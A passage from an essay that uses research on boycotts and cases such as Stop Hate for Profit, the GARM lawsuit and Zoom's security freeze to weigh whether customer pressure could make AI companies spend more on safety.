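When a company has no well-known public brand, campaigners can put pressure on its customers instead. Boise Cascade, a timber company that logged old forests, sold mostly to other businesses, so RAN went to those businesses. The copy-shop chain Kinko's and the home improvement chain Home Depot agreed to stop buying wood products from old forests. Home Depot's competitor Lowe's gave in before RAN had run any advertisements. Boise Cascade now faced losing part of its market, and it agreed to stop logging in old forests. Campaigners could try this on an AI company that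 earns most of its money from businesses, by pressing well-known brands that build its models into their products.

A company that gives in has higher costs than its competitors until they do the same. After Citigroup agreed to RAN's demands on lending, its chief executive offered to call Bank of America and JP Morgan Chase, the next two targets, and urge them to follow, and RAN accepted. Managers at an AI company might find a demand easier to accept if they expected the same campaign to target their rivals within months.

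Rivals benefit until a boycotted company gives in. *The Competitive Effects of Consumer Boycotts* (Haan, 2023) presents a theoretical model in which a firm gains more from a boycott of its competitor than it loses from a boycott of itself. Managers of a boycotted company may therefore worry more about losing customers to rivals than about the organisers themselves.

### Why the largest company may give in fastest

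A large company can give in to a boycott sooner than a small one, even though it has more money. Innes explains why in *A Theory of Consumer Boycotts under Symmetric Information and Imperfect Competition* (2004; journal version 2006).

In the model, two companies sell similar products, and one has more customers. Each can use a harmful method of production or a clean one that costs more. An environmental group first asks each company to commit itself to the clean method. It then decides whether to boycott one of them and how much to spend on the effort. The more it spends, the less attractive the boycotted product becomes to buyers. A boycotted company switches to the clean method if

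boycott's penalty per unit ≥ extra cost of the clean method + cost of repairing its name.

Suppose safety work costs $2 a month per subscriber and winning back public trust costs another $1. The company will then give in only if the boycott makes the subscription feel worth at least $3 a month less to customers. A weaker boycott draws away some customers but doesn't change the company's conduct.

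The group must spend the same amount on a boycott strong enough to change either company, but changing the large one cleans up more production. The group is therefore willing to pay for a strong boycott of the large company, which either gives in quickly or commits to the clean method beforehand to avoid a boycott. Against the small company, the group may spend only enough to move some customers to its cleaner rival. The small company loses less money this way than the clean method would cost, so it holds out and the boycott continues.

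American boycotts between 1988 and 1995 fit the pattern. Innes reports that those lasting less than six months tended to target the dominant firm in an industry, while longer ones targeted a wider range of leading firms. So a boycott of OpenAI might have succeeded even if it ended within weeks, and a boycott of a smaller developer might last for years without ever having a chance of changing the company's behavior.

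The model assumes that a company cannot go back on its commitment, an assumption that fits AI companies badly. OpenAI promised a team a fifth of its computing power, then dissolved the team ten months later. If promises are that easy to break, a large company can make one to end a short boycott without changing much.

Innes also describes a result from Baron's 2001 paper that boycotts should rarely happen if both sides know how much damage one would do, because the activists will ask for something the company prefers to a boycott and the company will agree. On this view, boycotts break out mainly when the two sides disagree about how strongly the public feels. Many of the easiest victories would then happen in private, so the boycotts people hear about would be the harder cases.

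### American boycotts from 1990 to 2005

The best data on whether companies give in come from Brayden King, a professor of management at Northwestern University. His research assistants searched five national newspapers for articles from 1990 to 2005 that contained the word "boycott", and kept those about boycotts of publicly traded companies. *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) covers the 133 boycotts they found, which had 189 targets, and analyses the 177 targets with enough information. Religious grievances were the most common cause, at 23 per cent, followed by racial discrimination at 13 per cent and the environment at 11 per cent.

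King counted a concession if the company publicly acknowledged the boycotters' concerns and promised to meet their demands within six months. About a quarter of the boycotts won a concession, according to *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011), a press release from King's own business school, Kellogg. The measure counts promises, so the share of boycotts that changed what companies did may be lower. In a separate study, McDonnell and King found that some companies that didn't concede responded by trying to improve their public image.

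King distinguishes two ways a boycott can hurt a company. Market disruption damages the company's ability to gain and use money, customers and other resources. Mediated disruption occurs when third parties, chiefly the media, spread the boycotters' accusations and damage the company's image. A 1997 boycott of Disney shows how the two can combine. The National Hispanic Media Coalition, which had more than a million members, objected that Disney employed few Latino executives. Local politicians backed the boycott and all five newspapers covered it. Disney's sales stayed strong, but as the coverage continued its share price fell 3.48 per cent below the expected level. Disney eventually announced that it would promote eight Latinos to senior posts, and the coalition called off the boycott.

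King measured market disruption by comparing each company's share price with a prediction based on the market's movement. If a share normally rises 1 per cent when the market does, but falls 0.5 per cent on the day a boycott is announced while the market rises 1 per cent, the abnormal return is −1.5 per cent. King added up the abnormal returns for the day of the announcement and the day after, leaving out cases where other important company news came at the same time. The average two-day total was −0.46 per cent.

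Nothing the organisers did made a clear difference to this first fall. Large companies lost more, while companies with plenty of spare cash lost less, as did those that ranked high on *Fortune* magazine's list of the most admired firms.

Organisers had much more influence over mediated disruption, which King measured by the number of further newspaper articles in the next six months. Boycotts led by groups with at least 4,000 members attracted over ten times as much further coverage as those led by informal groups, and a celebrity's support roughly quadrupled coverage. Admired companies lost their early advantage on this measure, because they received 4.4 times as much coverage as unranked ones. But most campaigns that made the national news soon dropped out of it. The average boycott received only 0.59 further articles, and none received more than six.

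In the study, a further day of press coverage initially went with a 0.37 per cent rise in the share price. But each earlier article lowered the return by roughly another half to seven tenths of a percentage point, so the damage grew as coverage accumulated. Going from the average amount of earlier coverage to the largest amount in the sample lowered the share price by 2.77 per cent. The press release simplifies this to a fall of nearly 1 per cent for each day of national coverage, and elsewhere gives the figure as 0.7 per cent.

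An earlier paper, *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008), analyzed boycotts from the same years and the same kind of source. It found that companies were also more likely to concede when a boycott received a lot of media attention, and that this effect was stronger if the company's reputation had already declined. The results supported the prediction that companies are more likely to concede after a fall in sales or reputation.

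In the 2011 study, King tried to separate the effect of coverage from that of the share price. Companies whose shares had fallen were somewhat more likely to concede, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant once King controlled for the number of articles. The estimated effect of the share price was 0.10 both before and after this adjustment, and it had been on the edge of significance to begin with, so King goes too far in concluding that the effect became negligible. There is much stronger evidence that coverage matters than that share prices don't.

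Even the link between coverage and concessions could arise partly because journalists write more about a boycott when they can tell that the company is wavering. King counted only articles that appeared before a concession, which excludes reports of the victory but not this earlier coverage.

In the same analysis, small groups won concessions less often than large ones, and boycotts of several companies at once did worse than boycotts of a single company. Companies with more spare cash conceded more often, perhaps because they could afford to. That is discouraging for a campaign against OpenAI, which is still making large losses. *Social Protest and Corporate Change* (2016), which examined campaigns from the 1990s and early 2000s, likewise found that the effect of activism on companies depended on the context.

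King has since become less sure that companies need to respond. In *Do Boycotts Work?* (Northwestern Institute for Policy Research, 2017), King still called media attention the best predictor of success, but suggested that a company might do better to wait because so many boycotts were competing for attention. In Kellogg Insight's *In an Era of Easy Outrage, When Should Brands Take a Stand?* (2019), King described purchase records in which people who believed they had joined a boycott bought as much as people who did not support it. Even so, King thought boycotts were effective because of the bad publicity they create.

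### From consumer brands to AI companies

The success rate of one in four, which would be remarkable for a tactic that costs so little, applies only to boycotts that reached a national newspaper. If newspapers covered one boycott in ten and the other nine won nothing, the true rate would be 2.5 per cent. Nobody knows how many boycotts newspapers missed. Innes cites specialist newsletters that listed more than 200 American firms as boycott targets between 1988 and 1995, or at least 25 a year, whereas King's sample contains about 12 targets a year. But newspapers also miss some successes, because companies may give in to a private threat or, like Lowe's, before the campaign against them begins.

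The demands in King's sample were also often cheap to meet. Toyota faced a boycott in 2001 over an advertisement that the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson considered racist. It withdrew the advertisement and announced a 35 per cent increase in its spending with minority businesses. Withdrawing an advertisement costs very little, and even the larger spending promise covered money that Toyota would have spent on suppliers anyway. A demand for $1.8 billion a year in computing power resembles these cases much less than a demand for an apology or a published safety plan does.

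Many of the targets were well-known listed companies, such as Disney, Toyota and Burger King. Until recently, the share-price results did not apply directly to most of the leading AI developers, because they were privately held. Since June 2026, SpaceX (which owns xAI) has raised $75 billion by listing its shares and Anthropic has raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that up to a fifth of the shares in Anthropic's sale were for individual investors. OpenAI is still private, while Google's parent company and Meta listed long ago.

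Anthropic's share price is now the easiest place to look for investors' reactions to an AI boycott. The share prices of SpaceX, Google and Meta also move on news about rockets, search or social media, which could easily hide those reactions.

Anthropic was worth $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of public trading (Bhuiyan, 2026, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*). If the company in the earlier example is worth the same, a fall of 0.46 per cent, King's average, would reduce its value by about $6 billion. Raising its safety share from 2 to 5 per cent would permanently cost $300 million a year, which would also reduce its value by $6 billion if investors value each dollar of annual profit at $20. An average boycott would therefore be just about enough to win the smaller demand. Raising the share to 20 per cent would reduce the company's value by $36 billion,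 or 2.8 per cent. In King's sample, only the most heavily covered boycotts caused a fall that large.

This comparison is more encouraging for campaigners than the one with lost sales, because the share price also reflects what investors fear might happen next. But the $20 is a guess, and King's percentages come from much smaller companies. Managers may also expect the price to recover without a concession. If they concede, the shares may fall again when investors learn that the company has agreed to spend more.

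### Conditions to test

Theory and the American data suggest that a company is more likely to give in to customer pressure under the following conditions. A case where a company gave in without one of these conditions is evidence against that condition, and a case where a company held out even though most of them were present is evidence against the whole list.

1. The demand is cheap compared with what the company stands to lose.
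2. News coverage continues for weeks after the first announcement.
3. The company's sales or reputation were already falling.
4. The campaign concentrates on one company with a well-known name, and its customers can easily switch to a rival. LSE USAPP (2018), a blog on American politics, argues that boycotts work better in competitive markets and are rare against American airlines because four companies dominate the industry.
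5. An established organisation states what would end the campaign, and managers believe that it would stop.
6. Managers expect their competitors to face the same demand soon.

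## Advertiser boycotts of YouTube, Facebook and X

These conditions can be tested on large technology companies by looking at three advertiser boycotts since 2017, all over what users posted on a platform. For a platform, the closest equivalent to safety spending is spending on content moderation, which means finding harmful posts and removing them, labelling them or showing them to fewer people.

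Large social media platforms get almost all their revenue from advertising, according to *Stop hate for profit* (Hill, 2025), a study of campaigns that work through advertisers. So advertisers ought to be the customers that platforms fear most.

### YouTube, 2017

In early 2017 Alexi Mostrous, a journalist at the London *Times*, revealed that software was placing famous companies' advertisements on websites and YouTube videos linked to terrorist groups. The companies had paid to reach certain kinds of viewer, and Google's system chose the videos. Because YouTube shares advertising revenue with the people who post videos, some of the companies' money could go to extremists. Procter & Gamble, PepsiCo and others stopped advertising on YouTube and demanded "brand safety", the industry's term for keeping advertisements away from content that would embarrass the advertiser.

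Google did not publish YouTube's revenue at the time, so outsiders could only guess at the lost revenue. Analysts at the bank Nomura put it at about $750 million for the year. Google's parent company later disclosed that YouTube had earned $8.15 billion from advertising in 2017, so the loss would have been about 9 per cent of that. In 2018 YouTube's advertising revenue rose by 37 per cent.

YouTube responded first by changing which videos could earn money. From April 2017 a channel needed 10,000 views before it could carry advertisements. In January 2018 YouTube raised the requirement to 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in the previous year. It also used stricter keyword filters to decide which videos were suitable for advertising. Video makers called the resulting loss of income the "adpocalypse".

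These rules gave advertisers much of what they wanted at little cost to Google, because the video makers lost the money. The rules did much less for viewers, since an extremist video that earns nothing can still recruit people.

The second response looks more like safety spending. In December 2017 Susan Wojcicki, then YouTube's chief executive, said that Google would have more than 10,000 people working on content that might break its rules in 2018. If 5,000 of them were new and each cost $50,000 a year, the promise would have cost $250 million, a third of the revenue that Nomura's analysts thought was at risk. Both numbers are guesses, and the announcement did not give a starting figure. It also covered all of Google, without a separate figure for YouTube.

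Advertisers probably deserve some of the credit for YouTube's changes. In November 2017 journalists found advertisements beside videos of children that had attracted sexual comments, and more companies stopped advertising on YouTube. Google made its promise within weeks. Hill cites reporting that Procter & Gamble's year-long boycott played an important part in the changes.

But governments were pressing Google too. In June 2017 Germany passed a law that threatened large social networks with fines of up to €50 million if they failed to remove illegal posts quickly. British and French leaders demanded faster removal of terrorist material, and the US Congress questioned Google that autumn about Russian interference in the 2016 election. The boycott was probably the main reason for the rules on earning money, which mostly protected advertisers, but Google might well have hired more reviewers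 anyway.

### Facebook, 2020

The Stop Hate for Profit campaign began about a month after a police officer murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis in May 2020. Its organisers included the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, and the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. They objected to hate speech on Facebook and to the company's lenient treatment of inflammatory posts by President Trump, and they asked companies to stop advertising there throughout July.

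About 1,100 of the platform's more than 9 million advertisers joined the boycott. The advertising-data firm Pathmatics estimated that Facebook's top 100 advertisers spent $221.4 million in the first 29 days of July, 12 per cent less than the $251.4 million that the top 100 had spent a year earlier. That $30 million drop is about 0.1 per cent of Facebook's $21.5 billion revenue that quarter, and some of it may have come from budget cuts during the pandemic.

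Facebook's third-quarter revenue was 22 per cent higher than a year earlier. It might have grown even faster without the boycott, and an outsider could not have noticed a missing percentage point of growth, which was worth about $180 million. But any loss was clearly too small to threaten the company.

Facebook's 100 largest advertisers probably provided between 6 and 20 per cent of its revenue. Sheryl Sandberg, then its chief operating officer, had the company's full records and said in 2019 that the share was less than 20 per cent. Pathmatics estimated that the 100 spent $4.2 billion that year, or about 6 per cent of revenue, but it relied on the advertisements it could observe and may have missed some. If all 100 had left for a month, Facebook would have lost between 0.5 and 1.7 per cent of a year's revenue.

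Many advertisers stayed on Facebook. Procter & Gamble, which had boycotted YouTube for a year, did not join the campaign. Unilever suspended its Facebook advertising for the rest of 2020, but acted separately from the campaign. One activist told Hill that some companies the organisers boasted about had not really stopped advertising through Facebook.

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said the company would not change its policies "because of a threat to a small percent of our revenue", but it then changed some of them. The campaign's website listed ten demands, although Hill counts nine. The table compares the demands with the changes Hill describes.

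| Demand | Closest change |
|---|---|
| Appoint a top executive for civil rights | Created a senior civil rights post |
| Submit to regular independent audits of hate and misinformation | Promised an independent audit |
| Refund advertisers whose advertisements ran beside posts that Facebook later removed | None |
| Remove groups devoted to white supremacy, militias, Holocaust denial and similar causes | Removed groups from the violent Boogaloo movement; banned Holocaust denial |
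| Change policies to reduce hate and radicalisation | Banned posts that encouraged harassment; set up a team to study bias in its algorithms |
| Stop recommending hateful groups and content | None |
| Flag hateful posts in private groups for human review | None |
| End special treatment for politicians and remove false claims about voting | Put warning labels on disputed posts; removed more than 100,000 items that broke its rules on voter interference |
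| Create expert teams to review reports of hate and harassment | None |
| Let people who face severe harassment speak to an employee | None |

Facebook at least partly met five demands. It made no matching change on the other five, which would have required more staff, refunds or less promotion of content that kept people on the site. This fits the prediction that companies concede the demands that are cheap to meet.

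The five partial concessions also cannot be credited to the boycott alone. The campaign counted the civil rights audit that Facebook published in July 2020 among its successes, but Facebook had commissioned the audit in 2018. Prosecutors had linked the Boogaloo movement to the killing of a federal officer just before Facebook removed the movement's groups. Facebook employees had protested over Trump's posts, and a presidential election was approaching. Hill concludes, reasonably, that the boycott added to public criticism that led to changes.

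Even so, the case supports the argument that reputational pressure can work without a fall in sales. The organisers were well established and kept the dispute in the news for weeks, and King's data suggest that this matters more than lost revenue. They won mostly new rules. By Facebook's count, the number of people working on safety and security rose by about 14 per cent, from about 35,000 in 2020 to 40,000 in September 2021.

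### What Facebook did under pressure from Congress

Three years earlier, Facebook had increased its safety staff far more. In October 2017 it told a Senate committee investigating Russian interference that 10,000 people worked on safety and security, and promised to double that number by the end of 2018. By then it had more than 30,000. At an assumed $50,000 a year each, the additional 20,000 people would have cost $1 billion annually.

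Zuckerberg told investors in November 2017 that this spending would significantly reduce the company's profits. In July 2018 Facebook forecast slower growth and rising costs, including for security, and its shares fell 19 per cent in a day, but it kept the new staff. A boycott that works by frightening investors into supporting more safety spending would have pushed Facebook in a different direction from the investors who sold that day.

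Congress had two advantages over the advertisers. It could pass laws that would affect Facebook for decades, while the advertisers had promised to pause their ads for a month. It was also questioning Google and Twitter, so Facebook had less reason to fear that its rivals would avoid the same demands.

The comparison has weaknesses. The staff figures are Facebook's own and include contractors, and outsiders could not check who counted as a safety worker. Facebook also faced pressure from outside Congress. In May 2017, after users had broadcast killings on the platform, it announced that it would hire 3,000 more content reviewers. And Facebook had more obvious gaps to fill in 2017 than in 2020. But the difference between tripling the staff and increasing it by a seventh is large enough to suggest that the boycott had less effect.

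### The Global Alliance for Responsible Media

Facebook was able to resist the wider demands of 2020 partly because it was already negotiating with advertisers through the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM). The World Federation of Advertisers (WFA), a trade association, founded GARM in 2019 after a gunman used Facebook to broadcast an attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand. GARM brought together large advertisers, advertising agencies and platforms, including Facebook, YouTube and Twitter.

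In September 2020 GARM published a shared list of harmful and sensitive subjects, including terrorism, hate speech, drugs and explicit sexual content. The list defined a "floor" of content that no advertisement should appear beside. It graded content above the floor by risk, and each advertiser could choose how much risk to accept. Platforms reported on their performance every year.

Hill shows that Facebook, a GARM member, cited its commitment to GARM during the boycott, both in messages to advertisers and in its point-by-point reply to Stop Hate for Profit. A marketing director under pressure to leave Facebook could therefore say that the industry was already dealing with the problem. Facebook could also show that it agreed with advertisers about responsible moderation without agreeing to what the civil rights groups wanted.

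The two sets of demands differed because advertisers and victims of harassment need different things. If Facebook stopped showing advertisements beside a page that harassed a Black journalist, the advertiser's problem would be solved, but the journalist would still be harassed. The campaign wanted victims like the journalist to be able to talk to a Facebook employee. According to Hill, the opposition to racism that motivated the campaign did not appear in GARM's governing documents.

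GARM asked platforms to place advertisements carefully, and it also judged them by how well they removed content that broke their rules. Hill argues that this encouraged platforms to remove too much, including harmless sexual content, because advertisers were not harmed when a platform deleted something it should have kept. Other researchers found that similar standards hurt journalists and sexual minorities. Stronger demand for safety from business customers can therefore lead to stricter filters that the public would not have chosen.

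GARM lasted five years and gave advertisers agreed definitions and annual reports, which a one-month boycott lacked. But some observers doubted that platforms fully complied with its standards, and its members had limited influence. A representative of an international advertising association told Hill that its members mattered less to Facebook and YouTube than to television channels.

### X and an owner who would not give in

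Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and later renamed it X. He dismissed much of its staff and, in the name of free speech, dropped some of its content rules. Advertisers began to leave within weeks. *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott* (Scarcella, 2026) reports that they later told a court that each had acted alone because of doubts about brand safety. According to Claims Journal's *X Advertisers From Nestle to Shell Deny Musk’s Boycott Claims in Suit* (2025), they complained that Musk's changes let antisemitic and other toxic posts spread unchecked. Campaign groups encouraged advertisers to leave, but no single organisation could have brought them back by announcing that it was satisfied.

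This time the loss of revenue was large. Twitter had earned about $4.5 billion from advertising in 2021, and in July 2023 Musk said that advertising revenue had fallen by about half, or more than $2 billion a year. Yet X told Australia's online safety regulator that it had cut its trust and safety staff by 30 per cent between the takeover and May 2023, and the engineers among them by 80 per cent. In November 2023 Musk swore at departing advertisers, rejected their money and predicted that the boycott would kill the company.

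A manager who cared only about profit would probably have conceded. Suppose restoring the old level of moderation cost $300 million a year and brought back half of the lost revenue, or about $1.1 billion, nearly all of it profit. Conceding would then have been worth about $800 million a year. Unless Musk expected the advertisers to return anyway, refusing must have been worth at least that much to him.

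The rule for when companies give in therefore also has to include how much the owner dislikes conceding. If that dislike is strong enough, customers who withdraw more money will shrink the company but won't make it concede. In most listed companies, shareholders can replace a chief executive who gives up profits in this way, but X was private and Musk controlled it.

Baron and Diermeier's model allows for companies that refuse on principle. If activists think there is only a 20 per cent chance that a company will respond to pressure, and rewards and harm take the same resources to provide, the model suggests offering a reward four times as large as the harm they threaten. One episode at X may show what bargaining could achieve. When X dropped Unilever from a lawsuit in October 2024, Unilever said that X had "committed to meeting our responsibility standards", according to The Star's *Musk’s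 X reaches deal to drop Twitch from lawsuit over ad spending* (2025). But that promise concerned the safety of Unilever's brands, and only Unilever's account of it is public.

### Lawsuits against the boycotters

X's main response to its lost revenue was to sue the WFA and several of its members in August 2024, accusing them of using GARM to organise an illegal boycott that cost X billions of dollars. GARM halted its work two days later, before any court ruling, because it could not afford to fight the case, as Webster (2024) reported in *The ‘ad cartel’ Elon Musk accused of collusion is shutting down*.

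American law gives consumers more freedom to boycott than it gives businesses. In 1982, in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware*, the Supreme Court held that the Constitution protected a peaceful boycott of white merchants in Mississippi by Black residents seeking racial equality. Businesses, however, are subject to the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may decide on its own to stop advertising on a platform, but it takes a legal risk if it agrees with other companies to do the same.

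X alleged that at least 18 GARM members stopped advertising on Twitter in November and December 2022, and that dozens of others cut their spending, according to MediaPost's *Judge Tosses Musk's WFA Ad Boycott Suit*. The defendants replied that X had not said who made an agreement, or when or where they made it.

On 26 March 2026 Judge Jane Boyle dismissed the case. According to MediaPost, she reasoned that X would have no antitrust claim even if there had been a group boycott, because X had not alleged that the advertisers meant to help one of its competitors, or that they went beyond refusing to buy ads themselves and tried to stop others from advertising on X.

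X appealed to the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, and called the advertisers' conduct "an unusually brazen group boycott", as quoted in MediaPost's *Musk Urges Court To Revive 'Brazen' Suit Against 10 Advertisers* (2026). The Justice Department sided with X, according to MediaPost's *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers* (2026).

The appeal concerns what kind of harm a company must suffer before it can sue under antitrust law. Yun (2026), in *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant*, argues that buyers who bargain jointly harm the seller directly, so the seller should not have to show that a competitor was involved. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI urges Fifth Circuit to clarify antitrust injury doctrine* supports neither side. It says that Boyle combined the question of whether the alleged boycott harmed competition with the question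 of whether X's losses were the kind that the law compensates. The institute thinks X's losses were of that kind but takes no position on whether the boycott harmed competition. According to Law360's *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*, the advertisers have asked the court to uphold the dismissal, arguing that X sued only because it lost customers to its competitors.

On 29 July, WFA (2026) announced that it had settled with X and would not restart GARM or form anything similar. MediaPost's *WFA, X Settle GARM Suit* reports that the WFA declined to give the exact terms. X had lost in the trial court but still made sure that GARM would not return. A similar suit by the video platform Rumble also failed, but JURIST's *US federal judge dismisses Trump-tied media company’s antitrust lawsuit* reports that the court left Rumble free to try again.

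### What US regulators now forbid

Regulators have gone further than the courts. In April 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, and eight states accused the advertising agencies WPP, Publicis and Dentsu of illegally agreeing on common brand safety standards through GARM and another trade body. The FTC argued that agencies should compete by offering different standards, and that a shared standard deprived disfavoured political views of advertising money. All three agreed to court orders. The FTC later added Havas, so all six of the largest agencies are now under such orders. Together they control more than $81 billion of American advertising purchases, according to Proskauer's *FTC focus ad deal signals viewpoint suppression is a risk*.

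The US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026) binds WPP for ten years and contains no admission of wrongdoing. It forbids WPP from agreeing with other agencies to restrict business with a publisher because of the publisher's news or political or social commentary. WPP also may not steer clients' money based on political viewpoint, a third party's journalistic standards or commitment to diversity. Each client may still tell WPP where not to advertise, but WPP may not offer one client's list of exclusions to another.

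Groups that investigate platforms have done better in court, though even those that eventually win have to pay lawyers for years. X sued Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog, after it reported in 2023 on offensive content on the site, and the FTC later demanded its records. A judge blocked the demand in August 2025 as probable retaliation for protected speech, and the FTC withdrew it in a settlement in May 2026 (Bensur, 2026, *FTC Settles With Watchdog Journalism Non-Profit "Media Matters For America"*). The FTC had also withdrawn its demands to two organisations that rate news sources. But X's suit continued, and in April 2026 a Texas judge ordered Media Matters to hand over employee lists and information about its editorial process (Brewer, 2026, *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists*).

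### From platforms to AI companies

Advertisers have much less power over AI companies than over social media platforms. Facebook would have lost nearly all its revenue if every advertiser had left. OpenAI's advertising brings in about $1 billion a year, or 2 per cent of its revenue. If every advertiser left ChatGPT, OpenAI would lose about as much as if 4.2 million people cancelled $20-a-month subscriptions.

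Advertisers also have less reason to object to ChatGPT than to YouTube. On YouTube, anyone could see a famous brand's advertisement beside an extremist video. An advertisement in ChatGPT appears in a private conversation, so it embarrasses the advertiser only if somebody publishes a screenshot. OpenAI could satisfy a worried advertiser by showing no advertisements in conversations about suicide or weapons. Like YouTube's rules on which videos can earn money, this would protect the brand without making the model safer.

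Other business customers likewise have more reason to press for safety measures that protect themselves than for ones that protect strangers. Campaigners who recruit these businesses will therefore have to write any demand for protecting strangers and persuade them to adopt it.

At least at Anthropic, the five largest customers can threaten the company more seriously than the 1,100 advertisers in Stop Hate for Profit threatened Facebook. Those five provide about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, while Facebook's top 100 advertisers provided less than a fifth of Facebook's.

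AI companies facing a boycott could also point to an industry body, as Facebook pointed to GARM. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to develop safety practices, so a company could truthfully say that it was already working on safety with its peers. Organisers can prepare for this answer by saying in advance what the forum's standards leave out, such as a minimum share of computing power for safety research.

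Musk's AI developer, xAI, may be a poor target for a boycott, even though it has the weakest safety staffing of the four developers Olson counted. xAI took over X in 2025, and Musk has already given up more than $2 billion a year in advertising revenue without restoring X's moderation.

Individual subscribers who cancel together face much less legal risk than businesses that agree to stop buying. The FTC's orders against the agencies cover politics, journalistic standards and diversity, and do not mention the safety of AI models. But general competition law still applies, and businesses would take a particular risk if they combined a boycott with a buycott. Boyle dismissed X's suit partly because the advertisers had not agreed to move their money to a particular competitor. A group of large companies that agreed to leave OpenAI for Anthropic could not rely on that reasoning.

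## Users and business customers who left: Uber, WhatsApp, Zoom and Microsoft

Users can leave a product without waiting for advertisers to act. Uber and WhatsApp lost individual users and did little or no safety work in response. Zoom and Microsoft also had large organisations among their unhappy customers, and both stopped ordinary development for weeks to work on security.

### Uber, 2017

In January 2017, taxi drivers at New York's Kennedy airport went on strike to protest President Trump's travel ban. Uber kept operating there and switched off surge pricing, which raises fares when demand is high. According to Business Insider, customers accused the company of profiting from the strike, and the hashtag #DeleteUber went viral.

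Companies rarely reveal what a boycott cost them, but Uber had to describe the risk to investors before going public. In its prospectus, Uber (2019) reported that "hundreds of thousands of consumers" stopped using its services within days.

If 500,000 people left Uber, it lost about 1.1 per cent of the 45 million monthly users it had worldwide at the end of 2016. A year later it had 68 million. At that rate of growth, it would have replaced the people who left in about eight days.

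The damage was probably greater in the United States, where riders could easily switch to Lyft. Uber acknowledged in its prospectus that bad publicity significantly affected its position there and in Canada in 2017. Donnelly, a blogger citing a *Wall Street Journal* chart, puts Uber's share of the American market at 78 per cent in early 2017 and 67 per cent two years later. #DeleteUber was only one cause of the damage. Others were the sexual harassment at the company that a former engineer, Susan Fowler, described in February 2017, and the heavy discounts that competitors offered in 2018.

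Uber's response cost it little. Within a week its chief executive, Travis Kalanick, left Trump's business advisory council, and the company promised $3 million for the legal costs of drivers affected by the ban. Kalanick resigned as chief executive in June, but by then investors were reacting to a string of scandals. The campaigners had not asked for safety work, and there is no sign that they caused any.

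Uber published a safety report in December 2019, which disclosed more than 3,000 sexual assaults during its rides in 2018. At one point the next day, its shares were down almost 3 per cent, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Uber loses $1.5 billion in value after reporting thousands of sexual assaults* (2019). Uber's prospectus had already listed reporting on safety among the things that might drive users away. An AI company that publishes its failures takes the same risk, so the threat of losing customers can also encourage secrecy.

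### WhatsApp, 2021

In January 2021 WhatsApp, Facebook's messaging service, told users they had to accept new terms by 8 February to keep using it. *WhatsApp delays privacy policy changes after users defect to rivals* (Vanian, 2021) reported that some moved to Signal and Telegram because they feared Facebook would get more of their data. Telegram's founder said 25 million people had joined it in 72 hours. WhatsApp would have lost only a little over 1 per cent of its roughly 2 billion users even if all of them had left, and many people kept both apps.

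On 15 January WhatsApp moved the deadline to 15 May. Its post *Giving More Time For Our Recent Update* (2021) blamed "misinformation" and denied that the update let it share more data with Facebook. DW's *WhatsApp delays privacy changes after backlash* (2021) pointed out that the company did not offer to change the policy.

WhatsApp was mostly right about the update. The digital rights group EFF found no extreme changes in it, but explained that WhatsApp had begun sharing far more data with Facebook in 2016, which many users had not realised. These users protested about a minor change more than four years after missing the important one. If users can overlook a change in how a company handles their own data, they are even less likely to notice when an AI company moves computing power away from its safety team.

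By May, most people who had seen the new terms had accepted them and the service was still growing, according to a WhatsApp statement carried by Zeus News. Android Authority (2021) reported that the company still planned to take features away from people who kept refusing. WhatsApp dropped that plan at the end of the month, after the Indian government had asked it to withdraw the policy and a German regulator had restricted Facebook's use of WhatsApp data. The users who left probably won the three-month delay, but regulators deserve much of the credit for the later concession, and the terms stayed the same.

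AI boycotts have one advantage over a boycott of WhatsApp, because a ChatGPT subscriber can switch to Claude even if their friends don't. Signal is of little use to someone whose friends are all on WhatsApp.

### Zoom, 2020

When the pandemic closed offices and schools, the number of daily participants in Zoom's video meetings rose from 10 million in December 2019 to 300 million in April 2020. Strangers broke into lessons and meetings to shout abuse or show pornography, a practice that became known as "Zoombombing". Journalists also found that Zoom had falsely advertised end-to-end encryption, which lets only the participants see or hear a meeting. Zoom held keys that could have given it access.

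Several large companies, including SpaceX, banned Zoom, according to UC Today's *Zoom's Halfway to Realizing 90-Day Security Plan* (2020). New York City's schools, which have about a million pupils, told teachers to stop using it in early April.

On 1 April Zoom's chief executive, Eric Yuan, announced a 90-day freeze on all new features unrelated to privacy, safety or security. SpaceX had already banned Zoom, but New York's schools did so later, so their ban could only have influenced how Zoom carried out the plan.

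Zoom delivered much of what it had promised:

- By mid-April it had turned on passwords and waiting rooms by default for users of its free plan, and it required passwords in its programme for schools, according to a company update copied in Calderon-Serrano (2020), in *ZOOM 90-Day Security Plan Progress Report*.
- Zoom (2020) set up a council of security chiefs and hired Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, as an adviser.
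- It released a new version with stronger encryption, paid outside experts to try to break into its systems, and improved its rewards for people who reported flaws.

Zoom missed its deadline for a transparency report, according to TechRadar's *Zoom confirms it missed this major security milestone*. It did not release end-to-end encryption until late October and had at first planned to exclude free users, according to PYMNTS's *Zoom strikes FTC settlement over deceptive privacy practices*.

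New York's schools allowed Zoom again in May, after the company had made changes for them. A single large customer can negotiate like this because, unlike a crowd of former subscribers, it can say what changes it needs and return once the company makes them.

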